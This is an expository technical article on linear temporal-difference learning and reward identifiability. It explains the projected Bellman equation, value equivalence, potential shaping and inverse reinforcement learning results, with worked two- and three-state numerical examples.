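# Reward identifiability from temporal-difference fixed points: when linear value estimates fail to determine a unique reward and dynamics

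## What does linear temporal-difference learning compute?

Reinforcement learning studies agents that act, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many of these agents estimate how much future reward to expect from each situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods for learning this estimate. After each step, a TD method moves the estimate for the previous situation towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the new situation. In linear TD learning, the estimate is a weighted sum of numerical features of the situation, so the method learns a short list of weights.

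Reward identifiability concerns the inverse problem of recovering the reward, and perhaps the environment's dynamics, from the final weights. Whether this is possible depends on which equation the weights solve.

### States, rewards and values

In an environment with n states, a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Once the policy is fixed, the states follow a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The n by n transition matrix P, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of moving from each state to every state under the policy, so each of its rows sums to 1. The reward vector r lists the expected immediate reward in each state.

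Later rewards count for less than early ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight. The value function V gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards. Since Pᵗr is the expected reward t steps ahead,

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

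Everything after the first term is γP times the whole series again, which gives the Bellman equation:

V = r + γPV

The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. Collecting the V terms in V = r + γPV gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I − γP has an inverse when γ is below 1, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. The reward vector and transition matrix therefore determine the values uniquely for a given γ.

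In an example with two states, the process always moves from state 1 to state 2. From state 2, it returns to state 1 with probability 2/9 and stays with probability 7/9, so the rows of P are (0, 1) and (2/9, 7/9). With reward vector (−0.8, 0.4) and γ = 0.9, the values are V = (1, 2), which satisfy −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1 for state 1 and 0.4 + 0.9 × (2/9 × 1 + 7/9 × 2) = 2 for state 2. State 1 has a positive value despite its negative reward because it leads to state 2, which has a higher value, so a high value doesn't imply a high reward.

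### Features and weights

Most interesting problems have far too many states to store a separate value for each one. Linear function approximation is the simplest way around this. It describes each state by k numbers, called features, where k is usually much smaller than the number of states n. The feature matrix Φ has one row of features per state, the weight vector w has k entries, and the estimated values are Φw.

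This saves memory but limits which value functions the estimates can match. Suppose the two-state chain has a single feature, with value 1 in state 1 and value 2 in state 2. The estimates are then w and 2w, so the estimate for state 2 is always twice the estimate for state 1, whatever the agent experiences. A value function is representable when it equals Φw exactly for some w. The true values (1, 2) are representable, with w = 1, but values of (10, 10) would not be.

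Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, defend the linear case on the grounds that it is tractable, requires little computation, and is a step towards understanding neural networks, which typically have a linear final layer. The inputs to that layer correspond to the features in the linear case, but a network's features usually keep changing during training, while Φ stays fixed.

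### The update

The idea of learning from successive predictions goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which corrected its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of the next. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, generalized the idea and illustrated it with a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday and then compares each forecast with the outcome. If the forecaster put the chance of rain at 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises the prediction for days like Monday, using Tuesday's forecast in place of the outcome that isn't yet known.

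With discounted rewards the recipe runs as follows. The agent is in state s, receives a reward R and arrives in state s′. Write φ(s) for the features of s as a column vector. The TD error is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate:

δ = R + γφ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw

The method then replaces w with w + αδφ(s), where α is a small positive step size. Each weight therefore changes in proportion to the value of its feature in the state the agent has just left.

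Only three moves can occur in the two-state chain. How often each one occurs depends on the share of time the process spends in each state. Over a long run, these shares approach the stationary distribution, which one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. Here it is (2/11, 9/11). The table shows how much each move changes the weight, in units of α, at w = 0.5 and at w = 1.

| Move | Share of all steps | TD error at w = 0.5 | Push on w at w = 0.5 | Push on w at w = 1 |
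|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2/11 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 2/11 | −0.15 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| 2 to 2 | 7/11 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At w = 0.5 the average push is 2.8/11, or about 0.25, so the weight tends to rise. At w = 1 the individual pushes are nonzero but average to zero, so a learner with a constant step size would keep fluctuating around the right answer indefinitely. The convergence theorems therefore require step sizes that shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit.

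### From the update to a system of equations

The same averaging works for any chain and any features. Let the state weighting D be the diagonal matrix of how often the method updates each state. From state s the expected reward is the entry of r for s, and the expected next estimate is the entry of PΦw for s. The average push on the weights is therefore

ΦᵀD(r + γPΦw − Φw) = b − Aw

with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr. Setting it to zero gives the projected Bellman system:

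Aw = b

These are k equations in k unknowns, and a TD fixed point is any weight vector that solves them. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses the term for the whole set of solutions, since the derivation does not guarantee that there is only one.

With one feature, A and b are single numbers. In the two-state chain, (I − γP)Φ is (−0.8, 0.4), so A = 1 × 2/11 × (−0.8) + 2 × 9/11 × 0.4 = 5.6/11. The reward vector is also (−0.8, 0.4), so b = A and w = b/A = 1. The estimated values, (1, 2), are exact. A learner that starts from w = 0 and makes the average update with α = 0.5 reaches w of about 0.95 after ten updates.

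Other methods besides TD learning also solve this system. Least-squares TD (LSTD) estimates A and b from data and solves for w directly. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits the weights to a frozen set of targets, and partial versions of it resemble the target networks of deep reinforcement learning, where a frozen copy of the network supplies the targets for a while. Wu and colleagues show that, with linearly independent features, TD and all of these methods solve the same equations. The iterative methods differ in their preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies both sides of the system and affects whether and how they converge without changing the solution. They also show that TD can converge where fitted Q-iteration fails, and vice versa. Because the methods share these equations, someone working on the inverse problem can apply Aw = b to a converged weight vector without knowing which of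 them produced it. Their analysis covers values of state-action pairs, but the algebra is the same for states.

### What the projection does

The word "projected" needs explaining. Ideally Φw would satisfy the Bellman equation itself, that is, Φw = r + γPΦw. Usually no w manages this. The left side is confined to combinations of the features, and the right side seldom is. TD learning settles for less: take the right side, move it to the nearest vector that the features can express, and ask that the result equal Φw. In symbols,

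Φw = Π(r + γPΦw), where Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD

The formula for Π comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* and assumes linearly independent features. "Nearest" means the smallest squared distance, with each state's error weighted by its entry in D, so the fit is tightest in the states updated most often. At the nearest vector, the leftover error e satisfies ΦᵀDe = 0. Substituting r + γPΦw − Φw for e gives Aw = b, so the projected equation holds exactly when the average TD update is zero. *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2020) places the projected equation in a larger class that includes the Galerkin method, which engineers use to approximate solutions to differential equations.

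In the two-state example, the projection changes nothing because the features can express the true values. If the reward is instead 1 in both states, the true values are V = (10, 10), which the feature cannot express because it fixes the ratio of the estimates at one to two. The nearest expressible values are about (5.26, 10.53), but TD learning does not converge to them. Instead, b rises to 20/11, w becomes 20/5.6, or about 3.57, and the estimates are (3.57, 7.14). They differ from the nearest values because TD learning projects the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which already contains the estimates, so errors feed back through the term γPΦw.

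With on-policy data, the squared error of the TD solution is at most 1/(1 − γ²) times the smallest squared error the features allow, a bound that Mou and colleagues credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. At γ = 0.9 this factor is a little over 5, and the actual ratio in the constant-reward example is 3.3. Mou and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible over all such problems when the states far outnumber the samples, although TD does much better on many particular problems. The bound doesn't help much with interpreting the estimates. An observer who knew only that they were (3.57, 7.14) might conclude that the agent had found state 2 twice as good as state 1, but the reward is the same in both states and the whole difference comes from the feature.

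### On-policy and off-policy data

So far the weighting D has been the stationary distribution of the policy under evaluation. Data with this weighting are called on-policy, and an agent collects them by following that policy. Off-policy data have a different weighting, and may come from a log of another policy's behaviour or from a sweep that visits every state equally often. The matrix P still describes the policy under evaluation, and only D changes.

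If the weighting in the two-state chain is (1/3, 2/3), the original reward still gives w = 1, because A and b both become 0.8/3. Any weights that exactly represent the true values solve Aw = b under every D. Under the constant reward, however, the same change of D moves the weight from 3.57 to 6.25, even though r and P are unchanged. So when the features cannot represent the true values exactly, the learned weights depend on the state distribution of the training data as well as on the reward.

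Off-policy weighting can also make TD learning diverge. Sutton's convergence theorem for linear TD required the states' feature vectors to be linearly independent, which takes at least as many weights as states and defeats the purpose of approximation. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy removed that requirement for on-policy data, showing that TD with linearly independent features converges to a single weight vector with probability 1. They also showed that for any sampling distribution other than the stationary one, there is some Markov chain and some set of features for which the weights grow without limit. Their fuller account, *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), explains why. The projection never lengthens a vector when length is weighted by D, but the same is guaranteed for P only when D is the stationary weighting.

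### TD(λ)

The method described so far is TD(0), which corrects only the estimate for the state just left. Sutton introduced it as one end of a family, TD(λ), that also corrects earlier states, giving less weight to those further back. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight fades. On average, this replaces the one-step target r + γPΦw with a blend of targets that use the rewards from one, two, three or more steps and then an estimate for the remainder. The resulting equations still have the form Aw = b, but with blended versions of P and r. At λ = 1 the target no longer includes an estimate, and on-policy learning converges to the projection of V itself. For the constant reward, this gives (5.26, 10.53), whereas TD(0) gives (3.57, 7.14). The error bound in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also tightens as λ increases. The distance from the truth is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times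 the smallest possible, a factor that falls from 10 to 1 as λ goes from 0 to 1 at γ = 0.9. These results apply in the limit of endless data. In Sutton's experiments on a small random walk, with ten sequences per training set, λ = 1 gave the worst predictions. The best setting was 0 when the learner went over the same data until the weights stopped changing, and about 0.3 when it saw the data once.

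### The inverse question

An observer who knows w and the features Φ may want to recover r and P. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every reward and transition model that fits what the observer knows. A quantity that w and Φ leave undetermined may therefore become identified once the observer also learns, for example, the transition matrix. More data of the same kind reduces statistical error, but it cannot determine a quantity that differs between two models if both fit everything the data could ever show.

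*Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed, 2019) discusses a textbook example of two environments that produce the same sequences of features and rewards with the same probabilities. One environment has two states and the other has three, two of which share the same features. When all the weights are zero, the Bellman error, the average squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, is 0 in the smaller environment and 2/3 in the larger one. A learner that sees only features and rewards therefore cannot determine the Bellman error, however much data it has.

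A simple count suggests that recovering r and P from w will be harder still. A reward vector has n free entries and a transition matrix has n(n − 1), because each row must add up to 1, so there are n² unknowns. There are only k weights. The two-state chain has four unknowns and one weight, and a problem with a thousand states and ten features has a million unknowns and ten weights. Some facts about the reward might still be recoverable from w, but counting doesn't show which ones, so it matters where the information is lost.

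Linear value estimates can fail to determine the reward and dynamics for three reasons. Even exact values fit many pairs of reward and dynamics, because a change in P can offset a change in r in the Bellman equation. The features also discard some information about the reward, since r enters the projected Bellman system only through the k numbers in b = ΦᵀDr. Finally, the system may not determine the weights uniquely, in which case the w found in a trained agent can depend on where training started.

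## If an agent's values were known exactly, would they fix its reward?

Even perfect features would leave one source of ambiguity. Suppose every state has its own feature, so that the learned estimates equal the true values, and an observer knows the value function V and the discount factor γ exactly. How much the observer can conclude about the reward still depends on what they know about the dynamics.

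### Known dynamics leave one reward

An observer who also knows the transition matrix P can rearrange the Bellman equation into

r = (I − γP)V

Each state's reward is its value minus γ times the average value of the states that come next. This gives one number per state, so exactly one reward vector fits.

Small percentage errors in V can cause large percentage errors in the inferred reward. If each value is off by at most ε, each inferred reward is off by at most (1 + γ)ε. Values tend to be much larger than rewards because they add up rewards over many steps. At γ = 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100. A 1 per cent error in values of that size can change the inferred reward by almost 2, nearly twice the true reward.

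### Unknown dynamics allow a reward for every transition matrix

An observer who doesn't know P can still use the formula, but has to pick a transition matrix first. For any P the observer picks, (I − γP)V is the only reward vector that reproduces V under that P. Exact values therefore rule out no transition matrix, but they determine the reward that goes with each one.

The previous section counted n² unknowns in r and P together. Knowing V gives n equations, one per state, so n² − n numbers remain free, which are the n(n − 1) free entries of P. There are 2 of them in a problem with two states, 90 with ten states, and 999,000 with a thousand.

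Two different models give the values V = (10, 5) when γ = 0.9. If each state leads to itself, the average next value is the state's own value, so r = (10 − 9, 5 − 4.5) = (1, 0.5). If the states alternate, r = (10 − 4.5, 5 − 9) = (5.5, −4). State 2 is worth 5 in the first model because the agent stays there and receives 0.5 at every step. In the second model, the agent receives −4 on every visit to state 2, which is worth 5 only because state 1 comes next.

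The difference matters once the dynamics change. If a change keeps the agent in state 2 forever, it collects r(2) at every step, for a discounted total of r(2)/(1 − γ), or ten times r(2). If r(2) is 0.5, the total is 5 and the agent should refuse an exit worth 0, but if r(2) is −4, the total is −40 and it should take the exit.

Intermediate dynamics give intermediate rewards. If b is the chance that the process stays in state 2 for another step, the reward in state 2 is 5 − 0.9 × (5b + 10(1 − b)), which simplifies to 4.5b − 4.

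| Chance of staying in state 2 | Reward in state 2 | Value of staying there for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −1.75 | −17.5 |
| 0 | −4 | −40 |

The reward for state 2 changes sign at a transition probability of b = 8/9. If the true probability is near 8/9, an observer must know it to within a few percentage points just to tell whether state 2 is good or bad in itself.

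The observer isn't completely in the dark, though. An average of next values can't exceed the largest value or fall below the smallest, so

V(s) − γ max V ≤ r(s) ≤ V(s) − γ min V

In the example, the reward in state 1 lies between 1 and 5.5, and the reward in state 2 lies between −4 and 0.5, so state 1 has a positive reward and a higher one than state 2, whatever the dynamics are. In general, the state with the highest value has a reward of at least (1 − γ) max V and the state with the lowest value has a reward of at most (1 − γ) min V, so the top state always has a higher reward than the bottom state. No similar guarantee holds for the states in between. With V = (10, 5, 0), the reward in the middle state can be anything from −4 to 5, while the top state's reward can be as low as 1 and the bottom state's as high as 0, so the middle state could have the highest or the lowest reward of the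 three.

The bounds are γ(max V − min V) apart for every state. If all the values are equal, that distance is zero, so V determines the reward even though it carries no information about P. More generally, not knowing the dynamics leaves the reward uncertain only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value.

### The cost of assuming the wrong dynamics

In practice, an observer will usually have some model of the environment, and it will be somewhat wrong. Write P′ for the assumed transition matrix. The observer infers r′ = (I − γP′)V, while the true reward is r = (I − γP)V. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

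r′ − r = γ(P − P′)V

For each state, the error in the inferred reward is γ times the difference between the true and assumed average next values. Mistakes about which of several equally valuable states comes next do not add to this error. If the true dynamics in the (10, 5) example are self-loops and the observer assumes alternation, the error is 0.9 × (10 − 5, 5 − 10) = (4.5, −4.5), which is the inferred reward (5.5, −4) minus the true reward (1, 0.5).

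If the observer assigns probability q to the wrong next states, the error in that state's reward is at most γq(max V − min V). This can be large compared with the reward. In the table, lowering the staying probability from 1 to 0.9 removes nine-tenths of the inferred reward in state 2, and lowering it to 0.8 makes that reward negative. A higher discount factor can make the error larger because it widens the differences between values. If the rewards are still (1, 0.5) with self-loops but γ is 0.99, the values are (100, 50). An observer who puts the chance of staying in state 2 at 99 per cent instead of 100 then infers a reward of 0.005 there, which is 99 per cent below the true reward of 0.5.

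The inferred reward r′ and the assumed matrix P′ together reproduce V exactly, so V alone cannot show that P′ is wrong. Only other evidence, such as observed transitions, could do that.

### A known reward need not reveal the dynamics

Now reverse the problem. People usually write the reward function of an artificial agent themselves, so an observer may well know r and want to recover P. The Bellman equation then becomes

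PV = (V − r)/γ

and for each state it fixes one number, the average value of the next state. With two states of different value, that is enough. In the (10, 5) example, a reward of 0.05 in state 2 is possible only if the process stays there with probability 0.9.

With three states, knowing the rewards as well as the values is no longer enough to determine the dynamics. Let V = (10, 5, 0) and r = (5.5, 0.5, −4.5), with γ = 0.9. The average next value must then be 5 from every state. This holds if every state leads to state 2, but also if every state leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. After the first step, the process is always in state 2 in the first environment and never in state 2 in the second, although both have the same rewards and values. With n states, knowing r as well as V leaves n(n − 2) of the n(n − 1) free entries of P undetermined, as long as the values aren't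 all equal and the rewards don't force any state's average next value to equal the largest or smallest entry of V.

The same thing happens in ordinary tasks. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes a deterministic maze with a reward only at the goal. The optimal value of a square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal. The value of a move therefore shows whether it brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which square the agent will land on when several are equally far from the goal.

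This kind of ambiguity is called value equivalence. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as a pair of reward and dynamics. A model's Bellman update under a policy takes any function v of the states and returns r + γPv, where r and P are the model's reward and dynamics under that policy. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if their updates agree for every policy and function in those sets. If the sets contain only one policy and its true value function V, a second model is equivalent to the true one exactly when V is also the policy's value function under the second model, because the true model's update returns V unchanged. The family of n² − n dimensions above is therefore one class of value-equivalent models.

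Grimm and colleagues see this as an advantage. An agent that plans with a learned model has limited capacity, and they argue that it shouldn't use any of it on distinctions that never affect its planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, likewise stresses that such a model can leave out aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle underlies several successful systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. But if a designer can choose among equivalent models, an observer can't tell which one is true. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model is left. A new function helps only if it isn't a linear combination of the functions already in the set. Determining the model completely takes n linearly independent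 functions, and a single value function provides only one of them.

An algorithm that extracts a model from values must choose among the models that fit them. Letcher and colleagues propose one such algorithm, P-learning, which holds the action values and the reward fixed and adjusts a transition model until the Bellman equation holds. They show that its simplest form converges to the solution nearest its starting guess. When many transition models fit, the recovered model therefore partly reflects the researcher's initial guess.

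### Reading deterministic transitions out of a value function

The prospects improve if the environment has no randomness, because the average next value is then simply the value of the next state. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, works with action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If a leads from s to s′ with certainty, then

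V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a))/γ

An observer who knows the reward and the discount factor can compute the right-hand side and look for the state with that value. Suppose V = (10, 5), γ = 0.9, and an action in state 1 has action value 5.5 and reward 1. The next state must have value (5.5 − 1)/0.9 = 5, so the action leads to state 2.

The method works only if every state has a different value, and when the values are inexact, the differences must be large relative to the errors. Let δ be a lower bound on the gap between any two state values. Adamczyk proves that the observer still identifies every next state correctly if no action value is off by more than ε, where ε < δ/(2/γ + 2). For γ near 1, the tolerance is about a quarter of the gap. In the two-state example it is nearly 1.2. But the gaps shrink as the number of states grows. A thousand states with values between 0 and 100 must include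 two whose values differ by about 0.1 or less, so at γ = 0.99 the tolerance is at most about 0.025.

For continuous states, Adamczyk replaces the gap with a steepness condition he calls reverse Lipschitz continuity, which requires the values of two states to differ by more than L times the distance between the states. The error in the inferred next state is then below (1 + γ)ε/(γL), so a steeper value function gives a more accurate answer. Letcher and colleagues object that the condition rarely holds in practice. When states vary in two or more dimensions, no continuous value function can meet it for any L above zero, because the function must take the same value at more than one point.

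Adamczyk tested the discrete version on an empty five-by-five grid with four moves and randomly drawn rewards. When he computed the values to high precision, the method found the correct next state for every state and action. He then stopped the computation earlier and earlier to make the values less accurate, and reports that the results support the theoretical threshold. The test confirms the algebra, but he calculated the values directly from the true dynamics, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on value estimates an agent learned from experience.

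In theory, ties between values are rarely a problem. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in any deterministic environment with finitely many states, exact action values for a single known reward determine the transitions for almost every reward function. "Almost every" means that a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being an exception. But people don't choose reward functions at random, and the maze with one rewarding goal is an exception. Letcher and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to the reward restores the guarantee. But small noise may create only small gaps between values, and the observer would then have to know the values very precisely.

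When ties remain, the method returns a list of candidates. Adamczyk suggests shortening the list with other knowledge, for instance that the agent can only move to nearby states. This approach doesn't work when transitions are random, because one average can't determine a probability distribution over three or more states. In that case, the observer needs values for several different rewards.

### What changes with action values

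So far, r has been the average reward under one policy, which excludes the reward for any action that the policy never takes. Action values, Q(s, a), cover these actions too. Each r(s, a) equals Q(s, a) minus γ times the average value of the next state, so the reward is again unique if the observer also knows the policy and the transition probabilities for every action.

If the dynamics are unknown, knowing action values instead of just state values doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Each state-action pair adds one equation, but it also adds one unknown reward and n − 1 unknown transition probabilities, where n is the number of states. In a problem with ten states and four actions, the 40 action values leave 360 free parameters, compared with 90 for a single policy's state values.

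Optimal state values are even less informative, because they don't determine which actions the agent would choose, even when the dynamics are known. The optimal value of a state is what the best available policy would collect from it. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that if v is any function of the states and the reward for each action is v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state), then v is the optimal value function and every action in every state is optimal. Any set of optimal values is therefore compatible with an agent that is indifferent between all its actions. It is also compatible with an agent that prefers some actions to others, because lowering the reward for some actions doesn't change the optimal values as long as at least one best action remains in each state. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, state 1 has value 10, and staying there gives a reward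 of 1. An action that leads to state 2, which has value 5, is as good as staying if its reward is 5.5 and worse if its reward is 3, but the optimal value of state 1 is 10 in both cases.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

In many tasks, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the next state s′. Values depend only on the average of this reward over the possible next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define S′-redistribution as any change to the reward that preserves this average for every state and action.

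Suppose an action leads to a green room or a red room with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 1 in either case, and another gives 2 for the green room and 0 for the red one. The average reward is 1 under both, so they produce the same state and action values. If a door then jams and the action always leads to the red room, its value stays at 1 under the first reward function but drops to 0 under the second. Rewards for moves that never happen are even less constrained, since they can be any number.

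This ambiguity remains when the observer knows the dynamics. With n states and a fixed policy, the reward has n² entries, one for each pair of current and next state. V supplies only n equations, which again leaves n² − n free numbers, this time in the reward alone. The equation r = (I − γP)V therefore uniquely determines only the average reward in each state, which is all that matters until the transition probabilities change.

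The same kind of reward makes the dynamics easier to recover when the observer gets to set it. Batra asks what an observer could learn about the transition probabilities from the optimal actions for every possible reward. With rewards of the form r(s, a), these actions leave an n(n − 1)-dimensional family of possible transition models around any model in which every transition has positive probability. The dimension is the same as before because the transition matrix of one policy can change slightly in any direction, and those changes determine the remaining transition probabilities. Rewards of the form r(s, a, s′) remove this freedom in every state with at least two actions, since the observer can reward the agent for reaching one particular next state and so test whether an action leads there. In practice, nobody who studies a finished agent will have its optimal actions for every possible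 reward.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Observers often have an agent's behaviour to go on and not its values. The field that tries to infer rewards from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, and its central difficulty complements the one in this section. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Less trivial examples come from potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Choose any number h(s) for each state, the potential, and add

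γh(s′) − h(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are γh(s₁) − h(s₀), then γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, and only −h(s₀) survives. In matrix form, the new reward vector is r − (I − γP)h, so the new values are V − h.

From any given state, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of policies and the optimal behaviour. With the potential h = (0, 10), the values (10, 5) become (10, −5). The value of state 2 changes from positive to negative, but the agent's choices stay the same. Shaping also explains why behaviour under a single fixed chain is uninformative about the reward. Setting h = V makes the reward zero in every state, and an agent with no choices behaves the same under that reward as under the original.

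Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out precisely how much the policy leaves open. They study agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often. The strength of the bonus is a number λ, the values include the bonus, and the observer knows λ, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the states, there is exactly one reward for which π is the agent's best policy and v its value function:

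r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

The last two terms are the reward that makes Batra's agent indifferent between all its actions, and the logarithm adds the preferences visible in the policy. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy supplies n(k − 1) numbers, because its probabilities in each state add up to 1. The values of the n states supply the remaining n numbers.

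Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let an agent in a two-state environment stay or switch states with equal probability. If v is zero everywhere, all four rewards are log ½, or about −0.69, and the agent acts randomly because its immediate reward and later value are the same whatever it does. If v = (10, 5), the reward for switching is about 4.8 in state 1 and −4.7 in state 2, while the reward for staying is about 0.3 in state 1 and −0.2 in state 2. This agent values state 1 much more than state 2, but it still acts randomly because in each state the difference in immediate rewards exactly offsets the difference in discounted later value.

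The policy and V together identify the reward if the observer knows P. The policy shows how the agent ranks its actions within a state, and V supplies the missing function of the state. Practical methods that use only the policy have to make an assumption about that function. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect takes v to be constant, which means assuming that the agent is short-sighted. They also show that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or environments can often determine the reward up to a constant.

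Skalse and Abate extend the analysis to rewards that depend on the next state and to other models of the agent. For the random-choice agents of Cao and colleagues, and for Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their optimal action values, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the same environment, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting or imitating the agent there. A perfectly optimal agent's policy provides less information about the reward, because its actions show which option is best but not by how much. If an agent sometimes picks inferior options, how often it picks them shows how inferior they are.

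The guarantees fail when the inferred reward is used with a different discount factor or different dynamics. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. They prove that for any observed policy, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance under the new conditions is arbitrarily close to 1. Any change in the discount factor is enough to cause this, provided that actions affect the transitions. A change in the transition probabilities is also enough, even in a single state. They also show that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics when inferring the reward is not guaranteed to recover even the right optimal policies.

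The cancellation in potential shaping explains why so little is needed. The added terms cancel only when the agent discounts with the same γ as the shaping. If the inferred reward contains shaping at γ = 0.9 and an agent uses it with γ = 0.95, a term of −0.05 × h(s′) is left over at every step. The policy does not limit h, so this term can outweigh the true reward. These theorems cover the worst case, though, and an observer with good reason to think that no reward exceeds some moderate size would face a much smaller range of possibilities.

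Knowing the values limits the error from a wrong discount factor, because V fixes the potential. Assuming γ′ in place of γ produces the error r′ − r = (γ − γ′)PV, which goes to zero as γ′ approaches γ. With V = (10, 5), self-loops and a true discount factor of 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.95 infers a reward of (0.5, 0.25), half the true reward in each state. Knowing the values does not give the same protection against changed dynamics when the reward depends on the next state. S′-redistribution leaves both values and behaviour unchanged, so the theorem about new transition probabilities also applies to an observer who has the exact values and the correct P for the original environment.

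## What do the learned weights retain of the reward and the dynamics?

The reward and the dynamics affect the learned weights only through the system Aw = b. The same system also describes a much smaller environment whose states are lists of feature values, and the weights solve that environment exactly.

### A smaller model with the same solution

Suppose someone tries to model an environment using only its features. They run two regressions, and D sets how much each state's squared error counts. The first regression predicts the reward from the current features and produces k coefficients:

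r_Φ = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀDr

The second predicts the expected next value of every feature from the current features, which takes a k by k matrix:

P_Φ = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀDPΦ

A state of this smaller model is a vector x of k feature values. It has reward r_Φᵀx, and the next state is P_Φᵀx. Adding up the discounted rewards gives x the value xᵀw, where

w = r_Φ + γP_Φr_Φ + γ²P_Φ²r_Φ + … = (I − γP_Φ)⁻¹r_Φ

Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved that this w is the TD fixed point. The proof is to multiply both sides of (I − γP_Φ)w = r_Φ by ΦᵀDΦ, which gives Aw = b. They write it out for equally weighted states and note that it carries over to other weightings. The proof requires linearly independent features, and w is unique when A has a trivial null space (Av = 0 only for v = 0).

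Learning values directly and building a linear model first therefore give the same estimates. Two environments with the same r_Φ and P_Φ also have the same w, even if they otherwise differ. With a thousand states and ten features, r_Φ and P_Φ have 110 entries in total, compared with about a million in r and P.

Both steps lose information. In the second step, any P_Φ fits a given w if r_Φ = (I − γP_Φ)w. This is the trade-off between reward and dynamics from the previous section, applied to the smaller model.

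In the two-state chain with feature values 1 and 2, P_Φ is 18/19, or about 0.947, and r_Φ is about 0.147. Dividing 0.147 by 1 − 0.9 × 0.947 gives w = 1, as before. The table compares the smaller model's predictions with the true chain.

| State | True reward | Predicted reward | True average next feature | Predicted next feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.147 | 2 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.295 | 1.778 | 1.895 |

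The predictions for state 1 are badly wrong. The model has the wrong sign for the reward and less than half the true next feature value. The estimated values (1, 2) are nevertheless exact, because the two errors cancel. Parr and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation at the fixed point is

r + γPΦw − Φw = (r − Φr_Φ) + γ(PΦ − ΦP_Φ)w

The first bracket is the error in the predicted rewards, and the second is the error in the predicted next features. In state 1 they contribute −0.947 and +0.947, which cancel. Parr and colleagues warn of this cancellation when the only feature is proportional to the true value function. Accurate values are therefore no evidence that the smaller model describes the environment accurately.

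The entries of P_Φ also need not be probabilities. They can be negative or greater than 1, since P_Φ only predicts average feature values. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give an example of a move with reward 0 from a state with estimate w to a state with estimate 2w. If a learner updates on this move alone, each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), so w grows without limit whenever γ is above 0.5. The smaller model gives the same threshold, because P_Φ = 2 on these data. The predicted feature doubles at every step, so its discounted value grows when 2γ is greater than 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that such growth cannot occur with on-policy data.

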